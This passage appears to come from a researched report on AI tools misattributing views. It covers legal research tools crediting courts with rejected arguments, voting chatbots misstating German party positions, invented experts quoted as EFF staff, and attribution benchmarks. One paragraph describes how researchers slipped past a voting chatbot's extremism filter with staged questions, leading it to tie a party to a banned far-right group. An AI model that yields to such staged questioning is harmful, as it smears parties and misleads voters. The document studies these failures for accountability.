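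Westlaw's tool wrote that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised section 3583, a federal statute on supervision after prison, as unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, but the Tenth Circuit appeals court rejected the argument. The opinion also discussed *Haymond*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision against one application of one subsection of the statute. Magesh and colleagues therefore list the error twice, as a confusion of the defendant with the court and as a misreading of *Haymond*.

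This error may have a different source, which the study does not examine. Westlaw's tool also draws on KeyCite, the database's system of warnings about whether a case or statute is still good law, and "recognized as unconstitutional by" reads like one of those warnings. If the phrase came from KeyCite, the model may not have confused the defendant with the court.

The third case, *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, concerned a scheme that used the interest on client money in lawyers' pooled accounts for charitable purposes. A Ninth Circuit panel held that this automatically counted as taking the clients' property. The en banc court overruled the panel and applied a test that weighs the circumstances of each case. Westlaw's tool reported the panel's view as the Ninth Circuit's.

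That sentence had once been true. A panel decides on behalf of its whole court, so its holding was the Ninth Circuit's position until the en banc court replaced it. In *Bragg*, the tool attributed a view to an institution that had never taken it. Here it named the right institution but gave a view that the institution had abandoned. A check that looked only for "we hold" would catch only the first mistake.

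In two more of the study's examples, Westlaw's tool attributed a trial court's finding to the higher court that had reversed it, an error that could easily occur with the builders' case too. In one, the Supreme Court of Alaska had let a jury consider a claim for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis. The tool's answer attributed to the Supreme Court the trial court's reasoning that public policy ruled out such claims.

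The researchers also found a legal form of attribution loss, in which Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. This happened in numerous answers. One, about when a court may decide two kinds of claim together, included an exception that appeared only in a Missouri opinion listed below the answer. Missouri's Supreme Court had overruled that opinion on this point. The researchers suspect that the software writes its answer first, adds citations afterwards and withholds any citation that carries KeyCite's red flag. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad law removes the case name they would need to find out that the rule had been overruled.

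### Why it happened, and how often

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model made the *Bragg* error by misdescribing a text it had been given, not because of bad retrieval. The passage that Westlaw's tool cited names Linden as the speaker. The researchers had more evidence than the broadcasters' auditors because the legal tools list the documents they retrieve, though not exactly which parts reach the model.

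In the same study, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval to only 20%. Westlaw's tool often found relevant text and then drew the wrong conclusion from it, so better search alone would not have fixed most of its errors. For Lexis+ AI, reasoning errors contributed to 28% of hallucinated answers and poor retrieval to 47%.

Agreeing with the user contributed to only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and none of Westlaw's. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, although Practical Law achieved this mostly by refusing to answer. By contrast, the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on BBC stories often accepted false details in a question. The legal study had only 22 such questions, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

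Magesh and colleagues give examples of courts credited with other people's views but do not report how often this happens. About 67 of Westlaw's 202 answers (33%) contained a hallucination, and the paper describes ten of them. Five of the ten credit a court with a view that belonged to a party, a lower court or an overruled panel. The researchers picked the ten to illustrate different failures, so the same share may not hold for the other 57. The rate of this error for Westlaw's tool on these questions therefore lies somewhere between 2% (five answers in 202) and 33%. The questions were deliberately hard, and the researchers do not present their results as typical of lawyers' daily use.

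### What the vendors promised

The dispute between the researchers and the companies is over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. On a narrow reading, this means only that each link leads to a real document. Westlaw's sentence about *Bragg* would meet that standard, because the case exists and the cited page is correct. One Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false answer.

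Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and provided it only after the researchers had released their first results. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the tests and restated its position as "our promise is not perfection", but repeated its promise about links. Working links do not solve the attribution problem, because they do not show whether the court held the view attributed to it.

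The study does not cover newer versions of these tools. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some later evidence, from interviews that began in March 2025 with 17 people who defend clients too poor to hire a lawyer. One of the 17 said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" in their answers. In this interviewee's example, a tool answered that Missouri courts would accept a defence of temporary insanity under certain conditions, and cited a case that did not support this. Nine of the 17, talking about AI tools in general, found current output unhelpful or unreliable for their work. These are interviewees' impressions, and the interviews did not measure how often the tools make errors.

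### Briefs that reversed the ruling

Court orders provide firmer evidence about individual errors, because a judge has compared the brief with the case. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe appealed the longer sentence his client had received for a leading role in drug dealing. His brief, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates to October 2025, had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". Howe admitted that CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer AI product, had produced the first draft and that he had not properly checked the result.

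The brief cited *United States v. Washington* for the claim that the Sixth Circuit had "reversed role enhancements on similar facts." The court had upheld the enhancement in that case, so the brief reported the outcome the losing side had wanted as the court's ruling. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case where the court found no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. But the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court ruled for him on a narrow point about how to count participants.

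Both cases exist, but neither contains the quotations attributed to it, and the judges found no similar wording elsewhere. The error in *Farris* therefore differs in kind from the one in *Bragg*. Westlaw's 2024 tool attributed a defendant's real statement to a court, while CoCounsel seems to have invented statements to match a reversed result. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. Its opinion cites Magesh and colleagues for the point that lawyers must check even the tools of trusted legal publishers.

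In an earlier California case, *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer had relied on such a publisher's assurances. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI errors, records that the filing contained one invented case and two misrepresented ones. When the court demanded an explanation in 2025, the lawyer named Lexis+ AI and pointed to its "hallucination-free" marketing.

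*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, shows that a claim can be sound even when it is attributed to the wrong source. The dispute was about whether the court could look beyond the official record of the department's decision. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, had accidentally overwritten a draft and used an AI tool to catch up. His brief attributed several statements against looking beyond the record to the Fourth Circuit, in three cases. In one of them, *Dow AgroSciences*, the Fourth Circuit had, according to the brief, refused evidence from outside the record. That opinion concerns whether a particular kind of official document can be challenged in court, and does not address adding to the record.

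The judge nevertheless noted that the "legal contentions in his filings were valid". Someone who checked only whether Renfer had described the law correctly would have approved the brief, just as someone who checked only the facts would have approved Gemini's sentence about bird flu. But in law, an argument's weight depends partly on who made it. A lower court within the Fourth Circuit must follow the Fourth Circuit's holdings, but it can ignore a lawyer's opinion, even a sensible one.

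*Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case from 2026, is the closest example of a rejected argument being presented as a ruling. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) reports that one brief cited the Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* for the proposition that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. The government had argued much the same in *Alvarez*, and the justices who wrote the lead opinion rejected it. It is less certain that a model caused the error. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyers to explain who had written the briefs, and they challenged the order instead.

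The *Whiting* opinion suggests that false authorities arise when a lawyer asks an AI tool for a citation to support an unsupported principle and the tool supplies one anyway. This could explain *Farris*, where a faithful account of *Washington* would have hurt the client. It explains *Fivehouse* less well, because Renfer's legal points were valid and should have had real support. In both cases, the misstatements favoured the side that filed the brief. A model drafting for one side may therefore be more likely to misreport a ruling than one answering a neutral question, but nobody has compared the two in these cases.

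### When the court itself quotes a falsehood

Orders about AI errors can also be misattributed. Dissenting in a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy case, Judge Hamilton complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" in one side's brief. The majority only reminded lawyers to "exercise care and diligence", according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. A summary that began "The Seventh Circuit condemned an astonishing number of hallucinated citations" would attribute to the court a severe criticism that the majority had declined to adopt.

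Legal publishers have already faced a related problem. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case involving a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, the judge attached a copy of one of the fake cases to his order and marked it as not to be cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake text into their databases, with links to other fake cases, but replaced it with an image within days.

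Westlaw now puts a notice near the top of decisions that contain suspected AI-invented citations, stating that those citations "are not attributable to the Court". By June 2026 it had attached the notice to 797 decisions, and Lexis had attached a similar one to 889. Summarisers need this kind of attribution label, but it applies to a whole document, so a system that splits the decision into passages could separate the notice from the citations. The notice also doesn't cover the ordinary arguments of a losing party, which appear in far more judgments.

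The published counts do not measure how often AI-drafted filings credit a court with someone else's view. Charlotin's database contained 2,184 decisions by October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, describes the database's categories as invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and overturned cases. Lexis plans a similar set of labels, including one for a "fictional holding" attributed to a real case. A defendant's argument reported as the holding would probably be classed as misrepresentation, along with cases cited for points they have nothing to do with. The database also contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed.

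### Can software check the brief?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems find errors in legal citations. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). The researchers checked those 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as accurate.

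The benchmark has five types of error. The table shows what share of each type two systems found in a test on 390 of the excerpts. GPT-5 ran as an agent that could take up to 30 steps and search the web and CourtListener, a free database of judgments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Opus 4.8 with similar tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
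|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| The quotation is not in the case | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |

Across all types, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found that share of the errors. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the system's warnings that are right:

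F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rearranging this gives P = F1 × R / (2R − F1), or 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550), which is about 0.41. The paper's figure for precision is 40.8%.

At these rates, if briefs like those in the test contained 100 errors, GPT-5 would flag about 207 passages. About 84 of the flags would be right and 123 would be false alarms, and GPT-5 would miss the other 16 errors. Someone checking the briefs would have to look up every flagged passage and still could not trust the rest. In a carefully written brief, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags, because such a brief would contain far fewer errors than the test excerpts did.

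Claude Code had the opposite weakness. Its warnings were right 76.1% of the time, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A court clerk with little time might prefer it, while a lawyer about to sign a brief would have more reason to choose GPT-5 and accept its false alarms. Some of those false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors.

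None of the five types is specific to words credited to the wrong actor within a ruling. Such an error would count as a case that does not support the claim, and GPT-5 found 83% of those. It may find fewer errors like the one about *Bragg*. Liu and colleagues created most of the misrepresentations in the briefs by having a model change the meaning of a true statement of the holding, and the new statement will often appear nowhere in the opinion. Linden's promise does appear there, in almost the same words as the false summary, so a checker that searches for matching text will find it and then has to identify who is speaking. The 300 model-written holdings may include some errors of this kind, but the benchmark does not label them.

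The benchmark could also miss a dissent quoted as the court's opinion, because it counts a quotation as false if the words do not appear in the cited case, and a dissent is part of the case. If a brief credited "astonishing number" from Judge Hamilton's dissent to the Seventh Circuit, the words would still appear in the published decision. Lawyers are supposed to write "dissenting" after such a citation, but none of the five types covers leaving the word out.

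Liu and colleagues also compared citation errors across eight generations of ChatGPT models by giving each the same 92 drafting requests. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These figures count only citations to cases that do not exist and citations that carry another case's name, so the *Washington* citation in *Farris* would have counted as correct.

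Other legal tests come close to checking whether models can tell an argument from a holding, but don't require them to do so. *Large Legal Fictions* asked models whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, which tests whether they know who won but not whether they can assign each statement in the opinion to its source. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test in which a later judgment cites a case and the model has to choose which of five holdings belongs there. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) uses the same format but adds a "none" option, so a model can decline to choose. The losing side's argument from the same case would be a harder wrong answer to rule out, because it has the right names, facts and legal terms and differs from the holding only in that the court rejected it.

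## Positions ascribed to political parties and campaign groups

Political parties and campaign groups publish their positions, so anyone can check a model's account against the published version. This makes errors easier to prove than in the news audits. A party's answer to a question about rent control, for example, appears on a public website under the party's name.

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is an online questionnaire that the Federal Agency for Civic Education has published for every major election since 2002. Its editors write a set of political statements, such as "A general speed limit should apply on all motorways". Each party answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to each statement and may add a short explanation. Voters respond to the same statements, and the site shows them the parties whose answers are closest to their own. Because the parties answer officially, their answers count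 as institutional positions.

### Two voting tools and 38 statements

Before the German federal election of February 2025, voters could ask two AI chat tools about the parties' positions. Wahl.Chat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and WAHLWEISE on Meta's Llama. Both used retrieval-augmented generation to answer from party manifestos, and both were advertised as neutral.

Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, asked each tool where five parties stood on the 38 statements in that year's Wahl-O-Mat. They asked every question twice, once with "neutral" as an option and once with only "agree" or "disagree", for a total of 380 questions per tool.

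| | Wahl.Chat | WAHLWEISE |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed from the party's own | 25% | 54% |
| Range across the five parties | 21% to 32% | 50% to 62% |
| Answers that gave the opposite position | 5.5% | Not reported |

At these rates, Wahl.Chat reversed a party's position 21 times. For example, the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party, agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat answered "No" for them. Its explanation was that the FDP favours climate-friendly heating and openness to technology, so the party "could be opposed" to using only fossil fuels. But a party can favour climate-friendly heating without wanting to ban fossil-fuel systems. Wahl.Chat inferred a position from the manifesto and presented it as the FDP's own.

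WAHLWEISE often treated a lack of evidence as disagreement. For 84 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it gave a neutral answer when the question offered that option and answered that the party disagreed when the question didn't. The Christian Democrats, for example, were neutral on restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure. WAHLWEISE first answered that they agreed, because their plans for modern working hours implied that they might be open to it. When asked the other way, it answered that they disagreed, because it had found no sign that they wanted such a restriction. Perplexity had similarly treated a Georgian broadcaster's silence as a denial.

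It also questioned whether the Social Democrats, the chancellor's party, supported further military aid to Ukraine, although the party had stated its support in the Wahl-O-Mat and in its manifesto.

The headline rates overstate how often the tools credited a party with a view it didn't hold. For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted refusals and replies such as "no clear position" as neutral. These replies counted as deviations if the party had agreed or disagreed, even though a reply that no position was found doesn't misattribute one. Wahl.Chat once replied that its materials contained no explicit Green position on EU tariffs for Chinese electric cars. That may have been accurate, since a manifesto need not address all 38 statements. Wahl.Chat's rate of outright misattribution therefore lies between 5.5% and 25%.

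Some answers also changed from day to day. The statements came out only 17 days before the election, and when the researchers ran spot checks in the last week, they could not reproduce some of their results, particularly for Wahl.Chat.

The worst errors came from a question that assumed some party shared an extremist group's values. WAHLWEISE had a filter that blocked most questions about extremist groups, but the researchers got past it by asking first about education and then about which party was most likely to represent a group's values. The tool matched the FDP with the Osnabrücker Landmark, a banned far-right group, and cited the "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" of both.

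### The models' own opinions

Dormuth and colleagues also asked three models, GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, for their own views on the 38 statements. On average, the models' answers matched those of the Greens 79% of the time and those of the far-right AfD 28% of the time. News coverage of AI and elections can easily confuse this result with the one on how accurately models describe the parties' positions, but a model that agrees with the Greens can still describe the AfD correctly.

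Wahl.Chat did best on the AfD, with deviations in 21% of answers, and worst on the Greens, with 32%. If models misdescribed the parties they disagree with, it should have done worst on the AfD. With 76 answers per party, the gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that political leanings caused the errors.

Models' political leanings also vary with the test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Most models ended up near the centre, and only Grok stood out. The study did not test how accurately the models report a party's position either.

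### From memory and from a passage

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models, without giving them any documents, on 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat positions from 64 parties and four federal elections. The two best models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, got 67.1% right, while a program that always answered "agree" would have scored 47.5%. Many of the parties are tiny, and a model may confuse a party's position in 2013 with its position in 2025, so a voter asking about a large party today would probably get more accurate answers.

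Attia and Chudziak (2026) found in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that the form of the claim matters. They used data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders measure the share of a party's manifesto that deals with each issue. These shares measure emphasis, so they don't show whether a party is for or against anything. They asked seven models to say from memory how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised issues such as environmental protection.

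The models placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale, from "not a stated priority" to "core priority", 22.4% of the time. Choosing the lowest level every time would have scored 37.9%. When the models compared four parties, they correctly named the one that emphasised an issue most in 58.1% of cases, against 22.2% for the best fixed guess. A sentence like "The party cares more about welfare than its rivals" is therefore more likely to be right than "Welfare is a core priority for the party", although both sound equally well informed.

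The researchers then put the correct levels into the prompt, and accuracy on the four-level scale rose to 95.6%. The task was now close to copying, but the result showed that the models could use the scale.

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of what models do with a text. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then asked questions such as "What is the CDU/CSU's position on this statement?" They took the passages from explanations that parties had given to the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch equivalent, StemWijzer, and altered them in five ways. Three smaller models scored the answers for faithfulness, impartiality and whether their confidence matched the evidence.

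| What the model received | Average score, German election |
|---|---|
| A clear passage | 97% |
| The same passage among four irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage | 86% |
| A passage rewritten to hide the position | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

Models scored high in the third row by repeating the swapped position, because the benchmark tests how well they follow the passage. So in practice, a model will often repeat a misattribution that is already in its source.

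When the passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often answered from the first and left out the second. When there was no passage, GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually responded that they had no evidence but sometimes answered from memory anyway. 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position, but a reader would have no way to tell which ones.

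*Polistemics* also checks directly for attribution loss, where an answer presents a party's reasoning as established fact. This check is one of five questions in the impartiality score, which averaged 98%. The models did worst on another of the five, about softening a party's language, so they can't have failed the attribution question much more than 5% of the time.

This result is far better than the newsroom study's, but the task was much easier. The question named the party, the passage opened with a sentence like "CDU/CSU supports this measure", and there was usually no one else to confuse the party with. Also, no human judges checked the scores.

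Softening is a subtler error, in which the model names the right group but weakens its stance. The models, and GPT-5.4 in particular, toned down the language of German parties, most of all the AfD's. The AfD's score improved more than any other party's when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", so the name itself seems to have affected how the models paraphrased the text.

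### From a set of views to a party

In other tests, a chatbot had to do the reverse and name the party that fitted a set of positions, which requires knowing which positions each party holds.

In March 2026, shortly before Hungary's election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested whether the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini could match made-up voters to political parties. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) reports the results. Each voter profile held exactly the positions that one party had given to Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting tool, and Liberties gave each chatbot each profile ten times. Gemini identified the profile of the governing party, Fidesz, every time, and ChatGPT did so half the time. For the profile of Tisza, the main opposition party, Gemini named the right party once and ChatGPT never did. In half of its answers, ChatGPT instead presented the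 small Democratic Coalition as the closest match.

Tisza went on to win two-thirds of the seats, Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary of the full study. The chatbots had left out a party that was about to govern the country, and that had become a major party only in 2024. They also kept mentioning parties that weren't standing, which suggests that they were relying on out-of-date information about Hungarian politics.

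Recency can't explain every case. In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall found that five models recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held identical positions on the issues concerned. They trace this to the information about the parties that was available to the models. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

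The most recent result is more favorable to chatbots. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy views and priorities. Following the advice would have led most of them to a party closer to their views. But Gemini suggested the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW, two parties on the left.

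These tests are weaker evidence about attribution than the Wahl-O-Mat comparison. To recommend a party, a chatbot has to identify which party holds which view and weigh the issues against each other, so a bad recommendation doesn't show which step went wrong. The Hungarian case comes closest to showing an attribution error, because the profile copied Tisza's own answers.

### Quotes that a campaign group never gave

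Campaign groups have no equivalent of the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voting advice tool that lists parties' positions. Their positions are scattered over blog posts, court filings and interviews, so an outsider who doubts a quote may have to ask the group itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online, has twice published the results of checking quotes attributed to it.

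The first post, from September 2025, lists fake quotes attributed to two real staff members, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin. EFF found them on several websites, including WinBuzzer, a technology news site. In June, WinBuzzer quoted McSherry in an article about a copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and linked to a piece she never wrote. The same journalist repeated the quote in July and August. Another site, WebProNews, credited McSherry with a statement that EFF calls "not at all in line with EFF's stance".

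The Arabian Post quoted "Linh Nguyen from the Electronic Frontier Foundation" (EFF) on neighbourhood watch apps. Nobody at EFF remembers a colleague of that name, and EFF could not find a privacy expert called Linh Nguyen anywhere else. The site removed the article after EFF complained.

In June 2026, EFF described a more prolific case. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF experts: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None of them works for EFF, and EFF says none of them exists. After EFF wrote to the site, the site published another article quoting an invented EFF executive director.

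### How the articles came about

EFF suspects AI but doesn't claim to be certain. In its first post, it allows that "human sloppiness" could be the cause, and in its second it objects to invented statements "whether or not they're using AI". Only WinBuzzer has admitted using AI. Its founder and editor, Markus Kasanmascheff, told EFF that "this indeed must be a case of AI slop". He said he had used AI tools, which he didn't name, for research and citations and hadn't checked the results well enough. Wander, WebProNews and News-USA Today never replied, so nobody has established how their articles were produced.

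Kasanmascheff added that he had seen invented quotes attributed to EFF in particular, and that such quotes were otherwise unusual. He didn't know why. News stories about copyright and surveillance often include a comment from EFF, so a model writing such a story may add one, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Other newsrooms have explained more about how such quotes arise. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of cases, includes one from the Danish newspaper Berlingske, where a journalist asked an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article. The tool never received the article and made up experts and quotes. Berlingske later deleted seven paragraphs. This matches the "no passage" condition in *Polistemics*, but the outcome was worse, perhaps because the request assumed there were quotes to summarise.

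Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports and took quotes from the summaries. A Dutch journalist could not verify quotes in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 blog posts. Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted replies that there was nothing to paraphrase because she had never said anything like it.

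An expert who doesn't exist may be a deliberate invention rather than an AI error. News outlets quoted a supposed art therapist more than 30 times in a few months. She claimed to be "expert in residence" for a company that sells painting kits. A service that connects journalists with experts removed her profile after finding that her details were false. Somebody may have invented her on purpose, because a company gains publicity from such quotes, whereas EFF gained nothing from Linh Nguyen.

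### How an invented employee speaks for a real organisation

The phrase "Linh Nguyen from the Electronic Frontier Foundation" presents Nguyen as a spokesperson without EFF's authorisation. Readers have never heard of her and have no interest in her personal views. The only reason to quote her is that she works for EFF, so readers will take her opinion as EFF's.

Nguyen called crowdsourced neighbourhood policing "useful in forcing transparency" but warned that it could misidentify people. Because the article attributes this view to EFF, readers would conclude that EFF gives such apps qualified support. EFF doesn't say in its post whether it agrees with Nguyen, so the article is wrong to report that EFF said this, even if EFF does agree.

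An invented employee is also harder to detect than an invented quote from a real one. McSherry can deny a quote, and readers can compare it with what she has written. Nguyen doesn't exist, so neither check is possible. A search for her name finds nothing that contradicts the quote, and a reader may assume she is a junior employee with no public profile. Only EFF can say for certain that she doesn't work there. An invented executive director is easier to check but does more damage until someone checks, because people expect a director to speak for the whole organisation.

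Systems that work as intended can then spread the false position. A search tool that fetches the News-USA Today article would find a quote clearly attributed to an EFF expert. If the tool behaved like the models in *Polistemics* that were given one party's position under another's name, it would repeat the claim faithfully and cite the article, and an entailment check would pass the answer.

### Real employees and their employers

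The evidence that models mistake a real employee's personal view for the employer's position is only anecdotal, and the anecdotes don't quite fit. EFF's cases involve words that nobody said, so there was no personal view to confuse with EFF's. The CJR article, whose author belongs to Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, says that the center "is frequently cited in error" and that its researchers are often misquoted. It gives no figures and doesn't describe a case in which a researcher's own opinion was attributed to the center. The author also fears that AI-written biographies will present an aside at a panel as one of someone's deepest beliefs, but that would misrepresent the context of the remark rather than attribute it to an employer.

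None of the tests described here used personal posts, staff papers with disclaimers or remarks by former staff. The error rates for parties don't measure how often models mistake an individual's view for an institution's either, because the questions covered only a party's official position and never included a member of parliament who disagreed with it.

In April 2026 the New York Times attributed a quote to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, demanding that politicians who switch parties "resign their seats tonight" and stand for election again. An editors' note later explained that the quote was an AI tool's summary of his views. The newspaper replaced it with words from a real speech, in which Poilievre proposed letting voters petition to remove such politicians.

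The real passage begins "My personal opinion is". A party leader usually speaks for the party, but here he said he was speaking for himself, so the quote alone doesn't establish that the Conservatives had adopted the proposal. The invented quote had no such phrase. Politicians who dissent from their party could be used for a proper test, because the Wahl-O-Mat already records the party's official position and their speeches record their personal one. A researcher could give a model both records and ask what the party thinks, then remove phrases like "my personal opinion" and ask again.

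## What attribution benchmarks measure

Researchers use "attribution" for at least three tasks: finding the document that supports a sentence, identifying the publisher of a text, and working out who holds a view. Suppose a chatbot reads Ana Keller's guest column and writes "The *Morning Ledger* warns that the cap will push prices up", with a link to the column. The link leads to the right document and the *Ledger* is the right publisher, but the view is Keller's. A chatbot can therefore do well on tests of the first two tasks and still make the error SVT complained about.

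Most of the benchmarks described here test whether a document supports a claim. Whether they catch a view attributed to the wrong institution often depends on which parts of the page the checker sees.

### What "according to" allows

Much of the work on document support builds on a definition from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A sentence *s* is "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if the system supplies a passage *P* and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

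Raters judge what a sentence means in context. If a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old", raters check whether the passage shows that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A passage that gives his date of birth and the release date is enough, because a reader can work out his age from them.

The definition is less clear when *P* only quotes *s*. Keller's column repeats Jonas Reeve's promise that young families will be able to buy again, but only to reject it. "According to the column" can mean that the column vouches for the claim or only that the claim appears there. On the looser reading, a summary that leaves out Reeve's name meets the definition.

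Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters instructions that were stricter than the definition. Raters had to reject any output that was misleadingly worded or missing important context, so a rater who noticed Keller's objection could reject the sentence on those grounds. The result would depend on how important they thought the missing speaker was.

Raters did care about identity in at least one case. A chatbot's answer named Ann Veneman, while the passage said only "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the answer because they could not be sure the two were the same person. In a similar case involving the musician John Mayer, the raters accepted the answer, but two experts did not.

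One news summary from the same study attributed a view to the person who held it. Gary Johnson, manager of the English football club Cheltenham Town, had asked his players to sign a promise to do all they could to keep the club in the league. He told the BBC that some "signed it and didn't mean it". The summary kept the words "Johnson said", and the raters accepted it. Without those words, the summary would have presented his suspicion about the players as fact.

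Copying text does not prevent this error. Of the news summaries that raters could understand, they judged 99.4% attributable when a system had copied whole sentences from the article and 87.2% when a system had written its own. But a system that copied only Reeve's promise from Keller's column would reproduce the words exactly without showing whose they were.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean misattribution. Journalists' own summaries of the articles scored only 54.1%, partly because they included facts that weren't in the articles, such as a football club's position in the league.

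### ALCE's two citation scores

Even experienced raters needed more than four minutes to judge a news summary. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates such judgments. A system receives a question, retrieves 100-word passages and writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence. An entailment model then checks whether the cited passages support each sentence.

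Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the entailment model finds that passage P supports sentence s, and 0 if it does not. If C is the set of passages that s cites, then:

- **Citation recall** for s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all of C together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** for a passage c in C is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.
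- **A citation c is irrelevant** if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without c.

Unsupported sentences in an answer lower both recall and precision, while superfluous citations lower only precision. With five passages per question, the 2023 version of GPT-4 had a recall of 68.5% and a precision of 75.6% on one of the ALCE benchmark's three sets of questions. On another set, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the cited passages failed to fully support about half of the answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

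Gao and colleagues chose factual questions, such as when the United States broke away from England. These give a system few opportunities to credit a newspaper with a columnist's opinion, so the scores are weak evidence of how often systems make that mistake.

### Scoring an answer that names the wrong holder

The formulas can still be applied to such an error. Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about Keller's column:

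> Jonas Reeve, the finance minister, said his mortgage cap will bring house prices down within a year. The *Morning Ledger* warns that the cap will push prices up. Reeve said the central bank expects rents to hold steady. The author expects rents to rise.

Each of the answer's four sentences cites the column. The first also cites an article about Reeve's budget that doesn't mention the cap, for a total of five citations.

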